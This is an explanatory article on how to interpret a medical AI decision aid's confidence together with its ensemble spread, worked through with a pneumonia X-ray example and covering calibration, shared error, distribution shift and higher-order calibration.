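# Reading a model's confidence and its spread together: when a confident, low-spread output can be trusted

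## What the two numbers are and where they come from

A decision aid is a system that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person, the operator, who makes the decision. Some aids show two numbers beside the answer. The *confidence* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model assigns to its answer. The *spread* measures how much that probability changes when another model, or another run of the same model, processes the same case. For example, the operator might see "pneumonia, 0.96 ± 0.01". Aids report high confidence and low spread on some cases they get wrong, even though the combination looks like a reason to go ahead. How far the operator can trust the two numbers depends partly on how the aid computed them.

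Intelligence assessments and climate reports also give a likelihood and, on a separate scale, how firm its basis is. Everyday clinical language does not separate the two. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* that radiologists write "probably" or "may represent". A colleague who reads "probably" cannot tell whether the film was ambiguous or the radiologist had rarely seen one like it. From here on, the example is an aid that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia.

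### Confidence and calibration

A neural network in the aid turns the pixels of a film into a score $z$, which can be any number. The fixed function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 3.29 gives 0.964. If $p$ is 0.964, the answer is "pneumonia" with confidence 0.964, and if $p$ is 0.03, the answer is "no pneumonia" with confidence 0.97. With two possible answers, confidence never drops below 0.5, so "low confidence" means close to 0.5.

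We can call $p$ a probability because of how the network is trained. For each labelled film, training applies a penalty of $-\ln p$ if the patient had pneumonia and $-\ln(1-p)$ if not, so an output of 0.964 receives a penalty of about 0.04 when it is right and 3.3 when it is wrong. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, note that this penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its average is lowest when the stated probability equals the true frequency. In the ideal case, training therefore produces probabilities that match the true frequencies. With limited and lopsided data, which is normal in medical imaging, the network fits the quirks of its training films and its probabilities stop matching the frequencies.

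An aid has good *calibration* when its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy, so answers given at 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, gives the example of a weather forecaster whose "50% chance of rain" is calibrated if it rains on half of the days with that forecast. Calibration can't be checked on a single patient, so an evaluator takes a batch of films with known diagnoses, sorts them into bins by stated probability, and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the observed accuracy. The average gap, weighted by bin size, is the expected calibration error.

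A well-calibrated model can still be useless. Suppose that one patient in ten has pneumonia and the aid gives every patient a 0.10 probability of having it. The aid then always answers "no pneumonia" with confidence 0.90, which matches its accuracy of nine in ten, but it misses every case of the disease. Five models that all did this would also have a spread of zero.

### Two reasons to be unsure

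*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance or noise in the case itself. Early pneumonia and a little fluid can look much the same on a film, and even many more training films would not help the model tell them apart. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has not learned. If the training set held few films of children, the aid's output for a child is based on little data, and more such films would help. Spread is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

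The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is not entirely firm. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by what would reduce each. More training cases reduce the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. More measurements per case, such as a temperature or a blood test alongside the film, reduce the aleatoric part on average but typically raise the epistemic part, because the model has more to learn. On this view the split depends on which inputs the designers chose, and Dobriban similarly remarks that defining aleatoric uncertainty often comes down to "specifying what we choose not to predict".

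*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model meets in use and those its makers trained and tested it on. For example, a hospital that buys the aid may have older X-ray machines and sicker patients than the hospitals where it was tested, so the calibration measured there is no longer guaranteed. Epistemic uncertainty ought to rise, but the output probability often fails to reflect it. Heiss and colleagues explain that networks built from the common ReLU unit extend their scores in nearly straight lines beyond the training data. As an input moves further out, a score of 3 can become 6 and then 10, and the squeezing function turns 6 into 0.998. The main reason for wanting a second number is that confidence can rise because a film is unlike the training data.

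### Two ensembles with the same average

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained for the same task. The aid averages and compares their outputs. Suppose two ensembles, each with five networks, analyze one film.

Ensemble A gives 0.96, 0.97, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.96. The mean is 0.964 and the standard deviation 0.010.

Ensemble B gives 0.99 four times and 0.86 once. The mean is again 0.964, and the standard deviation is 0.052.

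(These standard deviations divide by five. Dividing by four, as some software does, gives 0.011 and 0.058.)

An operator who sees only the mean cannot tell A from B. In A, all five networks put the odds of pneumonia between 19 to 1 and 49 to 1. In B, four put the odds at 99 to 1 and the fifth at about 6 to 1. Whether this difference should change a decision depends on the decision threshold. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025), a study of uncertainty in radiology, notes that epistemic uncertainty widens the range of predictions, which makes the range more likely to include the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, all five networks in B still predict pneumonia. If the hospital treats without further tests only above 0.9, the fifth network's prediction is too low.

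B's spread may look small because a mean of 0.964 leaves little room for a larger one. Five probabilities with that mean can have a spread of at most 0.072 (four at 1.00 and one at 0.82), whereas five with a mean of 0.5 can reach 0.45. An alarm that goes off at a standard deviation above 0.1 would never flag a five-network ensemble whose mean for pneumonia is over 0.95, so what counts as high spread has to depend on the confidence it accompanies.

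Crossing high or low confidence with high or low spread gives four combinations.

| Confidence | Spread | Five outputs for "pneumonia" | Mean and standard deviation | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.96, 0.97, 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.964, 0.010 | A clear case of a familiar kind; rely on the answer |
| High | High | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.86 | 0.964, 0.052 | A confident answer that depends on which model gave it; check it |
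| Low | Low | 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.50, 0.53 | 0.510, 0.014 | An ambiguous film; get other evidence, such as a blood test |
| Low | High | 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.08, 0.52 | 0.510, 0.374 | An unfamiliar film; pass it to a specialist |

Heiss and colleagues compare the two low-confidence rows to a patient seeing several doctors. In one case, each doctor says they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, and in the other, the doctors give flatly contradictory diagnoses. The average is the same in both cases, but the sensible next step is different. Four of the five networks in the last row are fairly confident individually, even though their average is not.

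A prediction can have both high confidence and high spread. Hauke and colleagues plotted error against spread for eight findings on 34,860 chest X-rays. Most predictions had small errors and low spread, but every finding also had a tail of badly wrong, high-spread predictions, some of them made with high confidence. The researchers conclude that confident predictions are not always stable. The usual interpretation of the first row assumes that the five networks would not all make the same mistake, but networks trained on the same films may well do so.

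### How an aid produces the spread

The most direct way to measure spread is to train several networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five as a default. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the training films in a different random order, which is enough to make them learn somewhat different functions. The aid then runs each new film through all five and averages their probabilities. The researchers also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, but results got worse; a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases.

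Other researchers recommend resampling, partly because it makes the networks differ more. Heiss and colleagues conclude that the spread depends on the training recipe, down to the learning rate and batch size, and that designers usually choose these without considering spread. A spread of 0.01 in one manufacturer's aid may therefore correspond to 0.03 in another's. They correct for this by fitting two constants on labelled films held back from training. One rescales all the scores, and the other stretches or shrinks the distances between the networks' scores. Doubling those distances in ensemble A would raise its spread from 0.010 to 0.021 and barely change its mean (0.959).

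*Dropout* takes less computation. It began as a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on at prediction time, so each pass of the same film runs through a slightly different network and repeated passes give a range of outputs. Hauke and colleagues switched off 10% of the units at random and ran each film 30 times. In their system, the number after the "±" is the standard deviation of those 30 passes, and the number before it is the prediction from a separate pass with dropout disabled.

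The result behaves like epistemic uncertainty in one respect, which is that it falls with more training data. The same team trained ten classifiers on between roughly 138 and 137,593 films, and at every stage of training the ones with more data had the lower average spread. All the films came from a single institution, so the experiment doesn't show what happens at another hospital. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, cite evidence that the uncertainty from dropout tends to be much the same everywhere and does not rise where training data are absent. Laksara (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, abandoned dropout for a chest X-ray classifier after measuring an expected calibration error of 0.7588, and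 got 0.0728 with nine separate networks. The error with dropout is so large that a failed model seems a more likely explanation than dropout itself.

Both methods approximate something more principled, the *Bayesian neural network*. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. A Bayesian one has a probability distribution over each weight, which starts as an assumption (the prior) and which the training data then narrow. To read a film, the aid draws a complete set of weights $w_s$ from these distributions, computes the probability, repeats this $S$ times and averages:

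$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

Where the data constrain the weights tightly, the draws give similar answers. Nobody can compute the exact distributions for a network of realistic size, so engineers use approximations, most often variational inference, which learns a mean and a variance for every weight. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warn that the quality of the result depends on the approximation and on whether the prior was right, and Xu and colleagues report that variational networks often become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. With a language model, a simpler method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers.

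One common summary of an aid's set of outputs discards their spread. *Hesitation is defeat?* and Xu and colleagues both measure "uncertainty" as the entropy of the averaged probability, which is zero at certainty and greatest when all answers are equally probable. With two classes, this entropy depends only on the mean. Ensembles A and B both get 0.155 (in natural logarithms), so the operator learns nothing from the entropy that the confidence didn't already show. With three or more classes, it also reflects whether the remaining probability is on one rival diagnosis or scattered over several, but it still doesn't measure disagreement between models.

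Heiss and colleagues describe the usual fix, which is to compute the entropy of each network's output separately and average the results. This average is called the aleatoric part, and the rest of the total is the epistemic part. The epistemic part is 0.0016 for A and 0.029 for B, about eighteen times as much. These figures are on a different scale from a standard deviation, so an aid that prints either measure should state which it is.

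### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, a kind of probabilistic logic, writes the pair in another form. An opinion on "this patient has pneumonia" has four parts: belief $b$, disbelief $d$, uncertainty $u$, and a base rate $a$, which is the probability to assume in the absence of evidence. The first three sum to 1. Jøsang (2007), in *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs*, gives the probability as

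$$p = b + a \cdot u$$

so that the base rate decides how much of the uncommitted part counts towards pneumonia. With a belief of 0.90, a base rate of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.08 (which leaves 0.02 for disbelief), the probability is 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.94.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) mentions that users often set the base rate to 0.5. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, 0.1 would be more sensible and would change the probability to 0.908. The base rate affects the probability more as $u$ grows. When there is no evidence, $u$ is 1 and the probability equals the base rate. In a clinic where 95% of referred patients have pneumonia, the aid would therefore show 0.95 before anyone had taken an X-ray.

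Jøsang describes $u$ as *second-order uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about what the right probability is. *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) links $u$ to the beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, so $u$ can be converted into a spread. The curve gets narrower as $u$ falls. Under the usual convention, an uncertainty of 0.08 corresponds to 23 pieces of evidence, and the opinion above becomes 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.047. The 0.08 and the 0.047 describe the same state of knowledge, but an operator who mistook 0.08 for a standard deviation would overestimate the spread by more than half.

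In medical imaging, a single network can produce the belief masses and the uncertainty mass $u$ in one pass. Its last layer outputs an amount of evidence for each diagnosis, and the masses are calculated from that evidence, as *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* (2023) explains. Because only one model is used, $u$ here does not measure disagreement between models.

Jøsang gives two rules for combining opinions. If two observers had independent evidence, the first rule adds their evidence, and two opinions with $u$ = 0.08 merge into one with $u$ = 0.042. If they interpreted the same evidence, the second rule averages their opinions, and $u$ stays at 0.08. Using the first rule on shared evidence would make the result look more certain than it should. Networks trained on the same films and reading the same X-ray are much closer to the second case.

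The terms can also mislead. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, "first-order confidence" means commitment for or against a claim. It rises as $u$ falls, so it is closer to low spread than to high probability. In *Robust uncertainty representation in human-AI collaboration*, Cassenti and Kaplan (2021) discuss subjective logic for Army aids. They wanted experiments on how well users understand such representations before anyone settled on one.

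### What a "±" can stand for

In "pneumonia, 0.96 ± 0.01" the second number is disagreement between models about one patient. The same sign often stands for two other things.

"Accuracy 90% ± 3%" describes a test. Suppose that the manufacturer tried the aid on 400 films and it got 360 right. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/400} = 0.015$, and a 95% interval is roughly twice that on either side. The interval indicates how far the measured accuracy may lie from the accuracy over all films of that kind. It is the same for every patient, and testing on 4,000 films would shrink it without improving a single answer. (With fewer than about 100 test cases the simple formula can itself be inaccurate, according to work by Bowyer and colleagues that Dobriban reviews.)

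Hauke and colleagues report both kinds of figure in one paper. They used dropout to calculate a standard deviation for each film. They also measured how well the aid's numbers rank its wrong predictions as riskier than its right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence alone scored 0.74 and confidence with spread scored 0.77, a gain of 0.023 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.033). This interval applies to the gain measured in the experiment, not to any individual patient's film.

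The third use is a range for a predicted quantity. Suppose the aid also estimates how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues have each network output a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and compute the total variance as the average of the $\sigma_m^2$ plus the variance of the $\mu_m$. Suppose five networks predict 6.8, 7.0, 7.2, 6.9 and 7.1 days, each with a standard deviation of 2 days because patients with similar films recover at different speeds. The standard deviation of the five means is only 0.14 days, but the range for the patient is 7.0 ± 2.0 days.

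Engineers have often used the first figure in place of the second. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared this shortcut with networks that learn the variance, using a small artificial problem with 20 training points, and found that the shortcut gave a poorer estimate of uncertainty. In the hospital example, the shortcut would give "7.0 ± 0.1 days", which correctly describes how closely the networks agree but doesn't help a ward manager plan beds.

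## What theory says a high-confidence, low-spread reading can prove

The 2.0-day range for the hospital stay came from adding two variances, one within each network's prediction and one between the networks. The same sum works for a yes-or-no diagnosis. If pneumonia is coded as 1 and no pneumonia as 0, an outcome with probability $p$ of pneumonia has variance $p(1-p)$. This variance peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to zero when $p$ is 0 or 1.

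Five networks give five values of $p$. Write $\bar p$ for their mean and $\overline{p^2}$ for the mean of their squares. The average of $p(1-p)$ over the networks is $\bar p - \overline{p^2}$, and the variance of $p$ between the networks is $\overline{p^2} - \bar p^2$. When we add the two, $\overline{p^2}$ cancels:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \overline{p(1-p)} + \operatorname{Var}(p)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty when we know only the averaged confidence. The first term on the right is conventionally called the aleatoric part, which would remain even if we knew which network to believe. The second term, the spread squared, is the epistemic part. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) applies the split to classification and notes that regression work had long used it.

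Ensembles A and B both have a total of 0.0347, of which disagreement makes up 0.0001 in A and 0.0027 in B. That is only 8% of the total in B, even though one of its networks clearly differs from the rest. In the low-confidence, high-spread row of the earlier table, disagreement makes up 56% of the total.

The identity is only arithmetic on the five networks' outputs, so it holds exactly even when all five give 0.96 for a patient with healthy lungs.

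### Why high confidence forces low spread

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the variance between networks can't exceed $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. At a confidence of 0.97 that limit is 0.0291, so the standard deviation can be at most about 0.17. An ensemble reaches that limit only if 97% of its networks give a probability of exactly 1 and the other 3% give exactly 0.

A small ensemble has an even lower ceiling, such as the 0.072 given earlier for five networks with B's mean. For five networks with a mean of 0.8 or more, the ceiling is twice the distance from the mean to 1, so a mean of 0.97 gives a ceiling of 0.06.

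| Confidence | Largest possible standard deviation, any number of networks | Largest possible with five networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

In a reading of "0.99 ± 0.02", the ±0.02 is the most that five networks can disagree at that confidence. An operator may mistake the reading for two separate checks that have both come out well.

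Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, call this effect boundary suppression. It comes from the function that squeezes scores into probabilities. If two networks give scores of −2 and 2, their probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88. Scores of 3 and 7 are just as far apart, but they give probabilities of 0.953 and 0.999, so the standard deviation of the probabilities drops from 0.38 to 0.02.

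They divide the variance for each diagnosis by twice its mean probability, so that disagreement about an improbable diagnosis counts for more. In B, "no pneumonia" then contributes 0.038 and "pneumonia" 0.001. The sum approximates the entropy-based epistemic part, though not very well here (0.039 against an exact 0.029). Toure and Stephens detect such cases with a statistic based on how lopsided the outputs are. They treat the approximation as unreliable when the statistic is above 0.3, and in B it is 0.72.

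Toure and Stephens tested the rescaled score on 39,970 retinal photographs, using it to decide which cases a model should refer to a doctor. Across all referral levels, it reduced their measure of missed serious disease by 56.2% compared with plain variance. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* credits variance with giving the same value to a given amount of disagreement wherever the probabilities lie. Toure and Stephens reply that this property makes variance vanish for rare diagnoses. For an aid that reports mostly high confidences, their objection seems to matter more than the advantage.

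### When spread should change a decision

Suppose that treating at once pays 1 if the patient has pneumonia and costs 9 if not, while waiting pays nothing. At probability $p$ the expected value of treating is

$$p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$$

which is positive above 0.9. Because this is a straight line in $p$, averaging it over the five networks gives the same result as evaluating it at the averaged probability. A and B both come to 10 × 0.964 − 9 = 0.64, so the operator should treat in both cases. Spread has dropped out.

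A theorem in *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) leads to the same conclusion by a different route. Hoarau calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same set of outputs, the outcome occurs as often as the mean output predicts. Once the mean is known, the spread of such a model's outputs adds no information about the outcome. With such a model, films that get A's outputs and films that get B's both show pneumonia 96.4% of the time.

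Real aids may not meet this standard. Hauke and colleagues' chest X-ray aid ranked its errors slightly better with spread than with confidence alone, which suggests that its confidence was not fully calibrated and that spread partly compensated for this.

Spread can affect whether to look further before deciding. Suppose a specialist could tell the operator which of the five networks is right about this film, with each equally likely to be right. In A, the answer makes no difference, because every network is above 0.9 and the operator treats regardless. In B, there is a four-in-five chance that the right probability is 0.99, where treating is worth 0.90, and a one-in-five chance that it is 0.86, where treating is worth −0.40 and the operator would instead wait, which is worth 0. The average in B is therefore 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72 with the specialist's help and 0.64 without it, so the specialist's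 answer is worth 0.08.

| Reading | Best choice now | Value of learning which network is right | Value of learning the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, low spread (A) | Treat, 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 |
| High confidence, high spread (B) | Treat, 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Low confidence, low spread | Wait, 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Low confidence, high spread | Wait, 0 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The last column is for a perfect test of the patient, and spread doesn't affect it. A low spread is therefore a reason not to ask someone who knows this kind of film better than the networks do, but it isn't a reason to skip a blood test.

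### The case for acting on spread directly

Some theorists don't think the average is enough. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, recount a common complaint that a single, even distribution over the outcomes can mean either that we know they are equally probable or that we know nothing. Imprecise probability addresses this by replacing the single probability with a set of probabilities, called a credal set, which gives a lower and an upper probability.

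A cautious operator can then judge each action by the least favourable probability in the set. In A the lowest probability is 0.95, so treating is worth at least 0.50 and the operator treats. In B the lowest is 0.86, so treating might be worth −0.40 and the operator waits. Under this rule, the spread changes whether the operator treats, even when nobody is available to consult.

Many people's preferences fit the cautious rule. In an example that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer betting on the first urn whichever colour they have to bet on, although no single probability of drawing red from the second urn can justify both preferences. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and its defenders don't regard it as a mistake.

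The reply is that the rule sacrifices expected benefit and depends on an arbitrary choice, the number of networks the manufacturer trained. If B's mean is calibrated, a hospital that waits on every such film gives up 0.64 per patient on average. An extra network can lower the minimum output but never raise it, so training more networks would make the aid recommend treatment less often, and one badly trained network could block treatment for everyone.

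Part of the objection still holds. Suppose 100 patients have films like B's. The hospital loses 40 in total if the dissenting network is right about all of them, and gains 90 if the other four are. The average is still 64, but gains on some patients no longer offset losses on others, because all 100 cases turn out the same way. A hospital that cannot tolerate a loss of 40 has good reason to find out which networks are right before it acts.

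A deeper problem is that the equal weights give each network a one-in-five chance of being right, which nobody measured, and leave no chance that all five are wrong.

### Shared error

A network's error on a film is the probability it gives minus the true probability. Suppose these errors average zero over many films, each network's error has variance $v$, and the errors of any two networks have correlation $r$. A *shared error* is an error all the members make, so a high $r$ means much of the error is shared.

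The variance of the average error of $M$ networks contains $M$ terms equal to $v$ and $M(M-1)$ terms equal to $rv$, all divided by $M^2$:

$$\frac{Mv + M(M-1)rv}{M^2} = v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

The aid cannot compute this, because it doesn't know the true probabilities. It can only compare the networks with one another, and whatever error they share cancels out of every comparison. The variance that remains visible is about $v(1-r)$. (It is exactly that on average if the software divides by $M-1$, and a little less if it divides by $M$.)

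With $v$ = 0.04, $r$ = 0.9 and five networks, the visible variance is 0.004, so the operator sees a spread of 0.063. The variance of the true error is 0.04 × 0.92 = 0.0368, so the typical error is 0.19, three times the spread.

| Correlation between errors | Spread on the screen | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.089 |
| 0.44 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| 0.90 | 0.063 | 0.192 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.199 |

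The two columns move in opposite directions. With five networks, the spread overstates the error when the correlation is below 4/9 and understates it above that. Training more networks helps very little once the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.9, an ensemble of any size still has a typical error of about 0.19. If the aid shows 0.97 and is off by that much, the true probability must be lower, perhaps 0.78, and treating would then be wrong given the stakes described above.

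The operator can't infer the correlation $r$ from the screen either. A spread of 0.063 fits $v$ = 0.04 with $r$ = 0.9, but it fits $v$ = 0.004 with $r$ = 0 equally well, and the typical error is then only 0.028.

Errors that don't average out to zero are worse. If all five networks give probabilities that are 0.1 too high on films from portable machines, the whole 0.1 goes into the error and none into the spread. Hoarau discusses earlier work that splits epistemic uncertainty into bias and variance. It calls popular estimation methods "fundamentally incomplete" because they leave out the bias, which can't be computed in practice. Hoarau accepts that the spread of a calibrated model can't encode bias, but argues that the model's outputs can still be trusted locally, meaning on average over the cases that receive the same outputs.

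The errors of real networks can be highly correlated. Inoue (2019), in *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level*, trained two networks of the same design that differed only in their random numbers, and ran both on 50,000 photographs. The first network made 43 errors on the 5,000 photographs where it was most confident, and the second network gave the same wrong answer all 43 times. On the next 5,000, the first network made 139 errors, and the second gave a different answer for only 3 of them.

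Inoue's explanation is that averaging corrects random variation near a boundary that the networks have roughly learned. If the training data or the design prevented them from learning a boundary at all, every network is confidently wrong in the same region. Using a more accurate design for the second network produced no significant gain among the most confident fifth of the photographs.

This is an old experiment on ordinary photographs, it compared answers rather than probabilities, and a few of the 43 "errors" may be mistakes in the labels. But in that top tenth, the two networks gave different answers for only 2 of the 5,000 photographs, and the first network was right both times, so disagreement between them would have caught none of the errors.

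*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, nevertheless calls ensembles the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty, though it notes that their advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) distinguish variation due to the random numbers used in training from variation due to the particular set of training data drawn. An ordinary ensemble captures only the first, but this was the larger part in their experiments, which would explain why ensembles do well.

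However, their proofs assume that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly. If no setting does, the networks can all converge on the same wrong answer, and the error may not show up in either part of the variation.

### A change in the cases

Shared error does most damage when the mix of patients changes. Suppose that the aid gives a high-confidence, low-spread reading on 70% of familiar cases and is then right 98% of the time. On unfamiliar cases it gives that reading 40% of the time and is right on only half of them. Spread is doing some work here, since unfamiliar cases get the reassuring reading less often. If a fraction $u$ of patients are unfamiliar, the accuracy of the reading is

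$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.98\,(1-u) + 0.40 \times 0.50\,u}{0.70\,(1-u) + 0.40\,u}$$

| Unfamiliar cases | Share of all cases that get the reading | Accuracy at that reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69.4% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 67.0% | 95.1% |
| 30% | 61.0% | 88.6% |

The error rate more than quadruples from the first row to the last, rising from 2.6% to 11.4%. The operator sees the same confidence and spread throughout, but a reading implies the same error rate as before only if the mix of cases stays the same. With the stakes used above, treating on this reading is no longer worthwhile once unfamiliar cases reach about 26% of the mix. At 30%, they make up a fifth of the high-confidence, low-spread readings and account for 86% of the errors among them.

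Someone who monitored the aid over thousands of cases could notice the second column falling, but that is weak evidence because a run of harder but familiar films would have the same effect.

Recalibrating on the old cases doesn't solve this. Heiss and colleagues note that a network can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and underconfident on familiar ones while its average calibration looks fine. The usual correction rescales all uncertainties by one constant, so it can't raise some while lowering others. They add that how much uncertainty should rise on an unfamiliar input depends on prior knowledge. If we know that the true scores follow a straight line, confident extrapolation can be justified, but we can't determine whether it is from the networks' outputs alone.

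### Why one label per case is not enough

An evaluator can check confidence by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes, but can't check spread in the same way because there is nothing to compare it with. Bengs and colleagues distinguish three levels. An outcome has a true value, which we can observe. A probability also has a true value, which we can estimate from many outcomes. Uncertainty about the probability has no true value in the data, because it describes the learner's state of knowledge and depends on the learner's assumptions.

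Bengs and colleagues prove that training a single network to output its own second-order uncertainty pushes it to report full certainty about the probability, whatever the sample size. For example, suppose a network splits its weight equally between pneumonia probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Under the logarithmic penalty from the previous section, its average penalty is 0.40 if the patient has pneumonia and 1.50 if not. Putting all its weight on 0.7 would reduce those penalties to 0.36 and 1.20, so training favors the single value in either case. After three coin tosses with two heads, such a network would report with full certainty that the probability of heads is two-thirds.

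Designers usually add a second penalty for moving too far from complete ignorance. The reported uncertainty then depends on the weight they give this penalty. In a simulation of fair coin tosses, the uncertainty scale ran from 0 (full certainty) to 9.97 (complete ignorance). After ten tosses, the reported uncertainty was 0 with a weight of 0.00001, 7.4 with a weight of 0.1 and 9.96 with a weight of 10. With a weight of 10, the reported uncertainty was still 4.9 after 100,000 tosses.

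These results apply to networks trained to output estimates of their own uncertainty, including the evidence-based networks used in medical imaging. They don't apply directly to ensembles, whose spread comes from comparing the outputs of several networks. But the data contain no true value for an ensemble's spread either, so evaluators have the same difficulty checking it.

Hoarau's criterion can be tested with only one label per case, but it is too easy to pass. Five copies of one calibrated network would pass with a spread of zero on every film, including films for which the network had almost no relevant training data.

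### What repeated labels add

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use X-rays of injured bones to explain the difficulty. A model gives a 50% probability that the patient needs a cast. Either all the scans with this prediction are truly ambiguous, or half the patients clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, and the model can't tell which are which. With one label per scan, both situations produce half yes and half no labels, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

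If two doctors label each scan independently, we can tell from the pairs of labels whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. Ambiguous scans give yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no equally often, while clear scans give only yes-yes and no-no.

In general, if $q$ is the true probability for a case and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are its two labels (1 for yes, 0 for no), the average of $Y_1Y_2$ over a group of cases equals the average of $q^2$. Subtracting the square of the average label gives the variance of $q$ within the group, which the evaluator can compare with the spread. The variance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the clear ones.

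A model has *higher-order calibration* if, among all cases for which it predicts a given set of probabilities, the true probabilities have the same distribution as the predicted set. This redefines epistemic uncertainty as the real variation among cases that the model treats alike. Whether the networks' disagreement matches that variation has to be tested.

If a model gives 1,000 films the reading "pneumonia, 0.96 ± 0.01" and each film gets one label, about 40 labels will be "no pneumonia" whether or not the spread is accurate. If two radiologists label every film and the spread is right, both should say "no pneumonia" on about 2 films. If the true standard deviation is 0.05, the figure is about 4, which is hard to tell from 2. But if the films include 40 from patients whose lungs are plainly clear, both radiologists will say "no pneumonia" on about 40. A modest set of double labels would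 therefore expose a hidden group like this, which is the most dangerous failure, but couldn't settle the exact spread.

If the pair passes such a check, the mean and standard deviation give a range that must contain the true probabilities of most cases with the same reading, which confidence alone cannot do. Ahdritz and colleagues derive this range and show that, in the ideal case, at least 95% of the cases lie within 4.5 standard deviations of the mean. For A, at least 95% of such films therefore have a true probability of pneumonia above 0.918, high enough to justify treating each of those patients individually. For B, the lower bound is only 0.73. Pneumonia is equally common in both groups, but B's group could include many patients who should not be treated immediately.

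The guarantee applies to the group as a whole, so up to 5% of A's films may lie outside the range, and the model's output does not show which ones. The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same population as the double-labelled ones. Like ordinary calibration, it no longer holds under distribution shift.

Two labels per case are enough to check the variance split at the start of this section, but the entropy version needs more. Ahdritz and colleagues tested the entropy version on small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. They trained a network on ordinary single labels, used half of the repeated labels to correct it and tested it on the other half. Its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved with more labels per picture, with a significant gain beyond two. The pictures with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly odd angles and tight crops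 that people recognised easily, while the most aleatoric ones were mostly poor-quality pictures that labellers disagreed on.

An aid that fails the check can be repaired. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) correct the mean and the variance together. They add a little random noise to the two numbers, fit one smooth curve to predict the first label from the noisy pair and another to predict the product of the two labels, and use the curves to calculate the corrected mean and variance. Without the noise, or a substitute such as sorting cases into bins, the estimate of the calibration error might never converge, however much data was used. With the noise, the error of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ double-labelled cases, and they prove that no method can do much better.

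In medicine, the labels are hard to get. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that a health outcome happens only once per patient, so there is no second draw. A second radiologist's opinion is an imperfect substitute. Two radiologists with the same training may misread a film in the same way, and the check would then count the film as a clear case.

### Conditions for trusting the reading

An operator has good grounds to rely on a high-confidence, low-spread reading under these conditions:

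1. Someone has counted how often answers *with this reading* were right, on labelled cases that played no part in training. Good calibration overall won't do, because overconfidence at 0.97 can hide behind underconfidence at 0.7. If the aid was right on 388 of 400 such films, its accuracy at the reading is 97%, give or take 1.7 points.
2. The patients now arriving resemble the ones in that count. The pair can't establish this. It takes outside knowledge, such as which machines the hospital uses and who refers the patients, or a steady supply of fresh labels.
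3. The measured accuracy is comfortably above the break-even point for the decision, which was 0.9 in the example.
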